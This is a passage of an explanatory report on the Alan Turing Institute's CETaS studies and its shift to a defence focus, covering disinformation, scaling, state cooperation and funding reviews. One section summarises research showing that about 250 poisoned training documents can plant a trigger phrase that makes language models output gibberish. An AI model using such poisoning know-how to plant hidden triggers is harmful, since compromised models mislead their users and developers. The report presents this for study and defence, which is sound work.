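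CETaS recommended a government strategy for such crises, with indicators to watch, thresholds for stepping in and a formal way to share data with AI companies. It said companies should put prominent warnings on chatbot answers about unfolding events. It also asked Ofcom, the communications regulator, to look at the money people make from disinformation, which may be the most useful suggestion. Stockwell writes that after a car hit the crowd at Liverpool's victory parade in 2025, 40% of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from fake accounts that seemed to be run for advertising revenue.

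The thresholds are riskier than the warnings. A government that can press companies to act during a crisis may suppress true reports as well as false ones, because it often doesn't know the facts yet either. Unnecessary warnings would do less harm.

CETaS also sees a use for AI in the response. Stockwell describes DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues people out of conspiracy theories. In a test with 2,000 believers, conversations with it reduced their confidence in a theory by 20%, and some of the effect lasted up to two months. However, DebunkBot draws on a large body of knowledge about each theory, which isn't available an hour after an attack.

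The Cabinet Office announced protective measures in October, eight months after the report, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The timing alone does not show that CETaS influenced the measures.

### Poisoned training data

The February study also covered data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the sources AI models learn from. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Turing had tested this in the laboratory and published the results in October 2025 as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

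Souly and colleagues found that planting about 250 harmful documents in the training data was enough to compromise models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). This was true even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models safer because they learn from more text and the attacker would have to plant more of it.

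In the main experiments, the attack made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a particular phrase. This is much less serious than making a model covertly bypass its safeguards, and attackers may find complex behaviour harder to plant. The pattern may also not hold for the most capable commercial models, which are far larger than 13 billion parameters. An attacker would still have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and the effect would have to survive later training. Even so, the result means that developers can't count on the volume of their training data to protect them.

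### Advances beyond scale

In April 2026 CETaS turned from misuse to where the next advances in AI will come from. According to *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026), its researchers examined 15 emerging approaches, including new model designs, training methods and types of hardware. They concluded that larger models alone were unlikely to bring the next breakthroughs, and expected gains from combining techniques, especially in post-training (further training after a model has learned from a mass of text), tool use and the design of whole systems.

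That emphasis may understate the importance of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training and tools build on the pretrained model, so a better pretraining method would improve everything that follows.

Under standard scaling laws, each further improvement takes a larger increase in computing power, so if pretraining suddenly began to improve faster, the cause would probably be partly better methods. Such a speedup would therefore not support the idea that scale is enough. The researchers also found that AI could speed up AI research by letting developers pursue many more ideas at once, including ideas for improving pretraining.

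The researchers gave the government four priorities: a permanent group to assess new AI developments for national security, a broader base of skills, secure places to test advanced systems and hardware, and faster adoption. The group would be cheap and useful whichever AI technique succeeds. But Horton reports that access to large-scale computing will still separate leading countries from the rest, so Britain could spot a breakthrough early and lack the machines to use it.

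### Cooperation between hostile states

Another CETaS study examined whether China, Russia, Iran and North Korea work together on AI that could harm Britain. According to DIGIT's *How Worried Should We Be About Hostile State AI Collaboration?*, the researchers reviewed the literature, searched open sources for examples and developed scenarios with experts from government and universities. They found no direct evidence that the four cooperate as a group, but they did find "early indications" of cooperation between pairs of them. They described China as one of the most capable AI states and said China uses its relationship with Russia to signal intent.

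Open sources can't establish whether states are cooperating militarily, because states hide such cooperation. The scenarios help officials prepare, but they are not evidence that the events they describe have happened. CETaS nevertheless advised the government to prioritise disrupting such cooperation, alongside making Britain more resilient and building partnerships with trusted countries. It also recommended setting red lines and watching for early signs of cooperation, such as programmes that exchange skilled researchers. Watching for these signs is reasonable on this evidence, but disruption needs a stronger case because researcher exchanges are also a normal part of science.

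### Independence from security clients

CETaS gets access that few outside researchers have. Hughes and colleagues could run an exercise with 16 senior officials because the intelligence community wanted the answer, and the head of GCHQ co-wrote the foreword. A report like this reaches people who can act on it. The researchers also publish findings that reflect badly on their clients. They reported that officials struggled to interpret AI evidence, and Karner and colleagues included unflattering descriptions of the armed forces.

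GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which commissioned the report, influenced it mainly by setting its question. They asked how to communicate intelligence that AI had helped to produce, which assumes that analysts will use AI. Hughes and colleagues left out the use of such intelligence to justify investigations or apply for warrants, where a mistake would most directly affect a member of the public. They also left out attacks on the AI systems themselves, and could not discuss in an unclassified report how far the agencies had already adopted AI. The government called the report "independent", and Hughes and colleagues said the views were their own. But one of them was a serving diplomat and another ran a company that works on teaming humans with machines. Both jobs gave them relevant experience, but also a reason to favour adoption.

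These studies from 2024 to 2026 deal with spies, criminals, propagandists, rival states and unreliable tools, and none has loss of control over AI as its main question. CETaS is familiar with the subject, since Janjeva and colleagues raised the alignment problem in 2023. An agency that gives AI systems more autonomy will face the problem, even if the AI Security Institute may seem a more natural place to study it. The April 2026 study came close to the subject because it dealt with automated AI research, which many people who fear a loss of control expect to lead to it. Janjeva, speaking for CETaS about that study, warned that Britain would lose "our strategic advantage" if it waited.

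## Why was the institute told to focus on defence, and what has changed?

Security was one of many research areas at the Turing until 2025, when the government asked the whole institute to make defence its priority. Ministers wanted more British capability in defence and AI, and thought the Turing was spreading public money over too many projects. The complaint about too many projects was older than the concern about defence, and many who made it had no particular interest in defence.

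### The early critics

In a June 2023 report on AI policy, the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague argued that the Turing had not kept Britain at the forefront of AI. They proposed a new national laboratory to research and test safe AI.

Alex Chalmers, who writes about technology, blamed the institute's structure, arguing that a loose partnership of universities had left the Turing unprepared for language models. The University of Cambridge's *Ten years of Turing* (2025), slides by a computer scientist who sat on an early programme committee, supports part of this. It calls the original set-up "daft – exclusive, and fragmented at same time". Most partner universities kept some fields for themselves (Cambridge held back health), and Imperial College declined to join.

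The partnership explains the scattered projects better than the failure on language models. The Turing could never have matched the big AI companies' spending, whoever sat on its board, but it could have warned ministers about what those companies were building. UnHerd (2025) reported that researchers and former staff criticised it for failing to prepare the government for major developments.

In support of the institute, the Cambridge slides describe its group of research engineers, who build software with scientists, as a real innovation. They also criticise the funders for a five-year review that came two years late and for "noisy side channels from government" that undermined the independence of research. By 2024 hardly anyone was defending the institute's old breadth. The Turing conceded that year that its focus had been "more diffuse, sometimes siloed in independent programmes", but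 added that short-term core funding had held it back.

### The five-year review

A panel of outside experts reviewed the Turing for EPSRC, its main funder, between May and December 2023. The resulting report, EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute*, came out in spring 2024. The panel found "clear value" in the institute's work and praised its research on verifying fairness in AI models, its simulations of energy grids and farms, and CETaS's evidence-based reports.

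The panel was much less happy with how the Turing was run. Its founding universities still had too much weight on the board for a body meant to act for the whole country, and some researchers elsewhere felt "disenfranchised" or saw the Turing as a competitor. Financial oversight was "not sufficient to provide assurance as to how all public funding is spent". The panel was criticising weak controls and did not accuse anyone of misspending, though staff later did. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) used the harshest reading of the panel's findings as its headline.

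The panel set four conditions for further core funding:

- a revised governance structure
- clarity about what the Turing 2.0 strategy would do and achieve
- a business plan for carrying it out
- a financial plan for five years

The panel wanted the Turing to have at least £15 million a year for its core costs if it met its conditions. Jean Innes, the chief executive, replied that the institute had already rewritten its constitutional documents. In 2024, the government announced £100 million for the Turing. The money was spread over five years, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*. That is an average of £20 million a year.

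The review panel supported all three of Turing 2.0's "grand challenges" (defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and healthcare) and did not ask for defence to come first. It also wrote that a national institute should be "independent and impartial", with a board able to protect those qualities.

### Job cuts and Kyle's letter

In late 2024, 93 employees signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025). Having fewer projects reduced the number of jobs, and during the 2025 restructuring the Turing told about 50 staff that they were at risk of redundancy, according to Wikipedia's article on the institute.

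In July 2025, Peter Kyle, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, wrote to the Turing's chair, Douglas Gurr, that the institute should "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities". He also asked for new leadership and warned that the government could review the institute's long-term funding in 2026. According to Computer Weekly, Kyle wrote that current non-defence activity "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus".

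The word "reoriented" left some room for existing work, since a team that forecasts weather could do it for the navy. Commentators sometimes made the letter sound blunter than that. UnHerd described it as an instruction to shut most of the research programmes, and employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the money. But the letter did pair the demand with a funding review, and a charity that relies mainly on public money would have been foolish to treat the demand as optional.

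The government was unclear about whether it was giving the institute an order. Lord Vallance, the science minister, said in a written answer on 18 September 2025 that the government was working with UKRI and the Turing to deliver the secretary of state's vision. The next day, asked about the possible closure of the public policy programme, he said that the Turing was "an independent organisation" and was handling its consultations internally. Both statements are legally accurate, because the trustees make the decisions, but together they let ministers choose the direction and leave the trustees to answer for the closures.

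### The complaint to the Charity Commission

In August 2025 a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the Turing's leaders of misusing public funds and failing to deliver on the institute's mission, and alleged a "toxic internal culture". UnHerd was unsympathetic and attributed the complaint to people whose projects had been cut. Such people can still be right, and threatened employees are often the only ones with both the knowledge and the motive to complain.

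Innes and Gurr replied publicly to Kyle on 15 August. They called it "our duty" to use the institute's abilities to protect the country, and promised to "step up" defence work and build closer ties with the security world at board level, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). They said they would continue environment and health work where it served the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. If UnHerd was right that both had told staff they had no plans to alter the institute's focus, their position had changed.

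Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reported that Innes announced her departure on 4 September, saying it was the right time for new leadership. In the BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*, the complainants called her departure a "first step" and wanted the board and the other executives replaced too. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as science secretary in a reshuffle the same month, but in November Baroness Lloyd, answering for the department, still presented his proposals as reforms that would build on the institute's strengths.

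Gurr later said an outside investigation had found no substance in the staff's claims. The complaint was partly about the board he chaired, so his summary can't settle the matter. The Charity Commission closed its case in March 2026 with advice that reminded the trustees of their legal duties, and Gurr resigned on 1 April, according to AcademicJobs' *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review* (2026). The Commission keeps formal inquiries for its most serious cases, so advice is a mild outcome, and it does not establish that anyone misused money. But a regulator has little reason to remind trustees of duties it thinks they are carrying out well, so the complaint evidently had more substance than Gurr's account suggested.

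### The October 2025 programme

The Turing launched its new science programme in October 2025, before it had a new chief executive. The programme was less drastic than the change Kyle's letter had called for. Claridge (2025) reported in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* that defence and national security came first, but health and the environment remained.

The environmental part aimed to build a British capability for forecasting weather, oceans and sea ice, and to cut emissions from transport, manufacturing and infrastructure. The Turing said its recent forecasts ran "tens of times faster" than traditional systems and needed thousands of times less computing power, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025). For defence, the board hired Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore who had commanded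 the UK's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise it on how to support the government's plans.

By then, the Turing had removed 78 projects from its portfolio, but not all of them were cancelled. In August, The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI* had reported that a "significant" number of projects would be closed, completed or spun out.

### UKRI's verdict in April 2026

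UKRI published the outcome of a midterm review in April 2026. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* credits the Turing with "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but concludes that its strategic alignment and value for money "are not yet satisfactory". The reviewers made five recommendations:

1. a clear, single-purpose mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
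2. stronger and more transparent governance and choice of priorities
3. the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
4. closer engagement with the main stakeholders, including seats on the board
5. a framework for judging value for money, agreed with EPSRC

Only the first recommendation concerns what the Turing should study. The others could apply to any research institute. They also repeat much of what the earlier panel had asked for, two years after Innes reported that the constitutional changes had been made. The word "reinstating" in UKRI's third recommendation implies that the Turing had let its outside scientific advice lapse when it most needed it, while it was closing projects.

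The fifth recommendation slightly weakens the headline verdict. If the Turing and EPSRC still had to agree how to measure value for money, the reviewers had no agreed standard for calling it unsatisfactory. The spending is also hard to judge, through no fault of the Turing's, because an institute that changes direction halfway through a five-year settlement will have paid for work it then abandons.

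UKRI asked for a plan and success criteria by September 2026, to be followed by an independent assessment. Charlotte Deane, who is responsible for AI at UKRI, said the funder was ready "to make difficult changes where they are needed in the national interest".

### Williamson and the case for sovereign AI

The new chief executive, George Williamson, was due to start in May. He came from the government unit that builds devices for the intelligence agencies, so staff could tell a good deal about the institute's direction from his appointment alone. He made "national resilience" the main focus. The term covers defence as well as work such as protecting critical systems and detecting state-backed disinformation.

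Williamson also wants sovereign AI, meaning AI that Britain can inspect, control and keep running without anyone else's permission. He cited the US government's temporary block on Anthropic's models in June as an example. In a Guardian interview that Stan summarised, he said "both political and commercial pressures" could cut off access again. He accepted that the Turing can't match the budgets of the big laboratories and suggested that it build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups.

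He had company. Giacomelli (2026), in *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty*, argued that the country needs operational control of the AI behind its public services. (DSIT was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government reorganised in 2026.)

The danger is real, but small national models address only part of it. A hospital could use one to summarise letters, and no foreign government could turn it off. A team defending a power grid against attackers with the best models would want something stronger. Britain can download open models from abroad and keep running them whatever their makers decide, so the fear of a cut-off is not by itself a reason to train new ones. Better reasons are that the builders would know what went into the training data and that the country would keep people who know how to train a model.

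In October the Turing advertised for someone to lead this work, at a salary of £96,000 to £115,000. The advert, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, describes "medium-scale pre-training", distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) and models that run on limited hardware. It gives safety as one motive, on the grounds that relying on outside models limits how closely Britain can scrutinise frontier systems. The safety argument is weaker than the rest of the case, because although researchers would learn a lot from training a medium-sized model, they would need access to another company's much larger model to learn how it behaves. The leading companies also pay far more than £115,000 for people who can do this job, so the Turing will depend on candidates who care about the mission.

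On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" towards better value for the taxpayer, and that the institute was on the right trajectory. This was an improvement on April's verdict, although progress towards good value is still some way short of achieving it. Williamson had been in charge for about half a year, too short a time for much of the new research to have produced results.

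### How complete is the turn?

The Alan Turing Institute's job adverts show where it is putting its money. In July 2026 it was recruiting for a new defence centre, AI for Data-Driven Advantage, and for a post in a programme to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack. The nine vacancies in its *Vacancy Search Results* in October included three permanent engineering jobs in defence, where the programme "builds capability that gets used, not just published", and two senior posts in fundamental research.

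Another was a fixed-term job on making AI trustworthy in financial services, which includes designing and testing methods of AI assurance. This is close to the Turing's older work on safety and ethics, and the institute lists it under "Legacy Projects". The label suggests that the Turing will meet its existing commitments in this area but not renew them, although the project may be listed there only because it fitted none of the new missions.

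The environment is still a stated mission in both the sovereign modelling advert and the Turing's exhibitor page for London Tech Week. Neither mentions health, which was a grand challenge in 2024 and still part of the programme in October 2025. Health projects may well continue with charitable or private money, as the leadership had said they could, but the Turing no longer lists health among its purposes. The Alan Turing Institute's *Chief Technology Officer*, an advert from September 2026, gives the mission as securing "the UK's national resilience for the age of AI" and mentions no civil field.

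Public policy seems to have lost the most. Both co-directors of the programme had left by September 2025. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reports that, after Innes resigned, senior managers allegedly told a staff meeting that ministers had no interest in digital society and policy. This account is second-hand, but later events are consistent with it. Helen Margetts, who had led the programme, is setting up a Global Institute for Technology and Society at the London School of Economics, and Florian Ostmann also joined the university. The Turing's website still had a public policy section in May 2026, with pages for themes, people and projects, but such pages can stay online without anyone adding to the work.

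The AI Standards Hub continued into 2026 with the Turing as a partner, and CETaS kept publishing. CETaS also does policy research, but its work already fits the new mission. The remaining policy work is mostly about protecting the state and the public from other people's AI, whereas the work that left the institute was mostly about how the state should treat citizens when it uses AI.

### One mission or several?

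The best argument for a single mission is that the Turing's budget of £20 million a year is a lot for one programme but very little for a national effort across health, climate, defence, ethics and basic research. British universities already do good work in most of these fields, and the 2024 panel heard complaints that any one university could have run the Turing's programmes. Defence work, however, needs secure premises, vetted staff and officials who will share their problems, which a single university would struggle to arrange.

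An employee who had consulted colleagues told Times Higher Education that a single focus was "too narrow", because AI is valuable for its use across so many national priorities. AI does have that range of uses, but that doesn't mean one small institute should work on all of them.

Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, did not mind some defence work but called a near-exclusive focus on it "a perversion of what the original mission of the Turing was". He said that the country needs a body that gives "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI, and that ministers were using the shift to defence as cover for the institute's wider failures. DSIT replied that the Turing relied heavily on public funding, so it was fair for the government to have some input.

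Clement-Jones was right that two separate problems had become mixed up. The critics of 2023 and 2024 showed that the Turing needed focus and better management, but not that the focus had to be defence, and changing an institute's subject doesn't fix poor management. The government could have picked the safe use of AI in public services, where the Turing had written the official guidance and had few rivals. In defence, it has to establish a role alongside military laboratories and private contractors that were there long before it.

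Lost advice is also harder to replace than lost research. A health project can move to a university and carry on much as before. Advice on how the police or the benefits office should use AI is taken more seriously from a national institute than from a professor, and it is more valuable when the adviser doesn't depend on the security services for its next contract. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the new institute at the LSE can do some of this work, but the government has not made either its national institute.

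Williamson's choice of "resilience" over "defence" may ease the problem. Flood forecasts, hospital computer systems and public trust in information all plausibly count as resilience, so a good deal of civil work could return. But the more of this work the Turing takes on, the closer it comes to the broad portfolio that got it into trouble.
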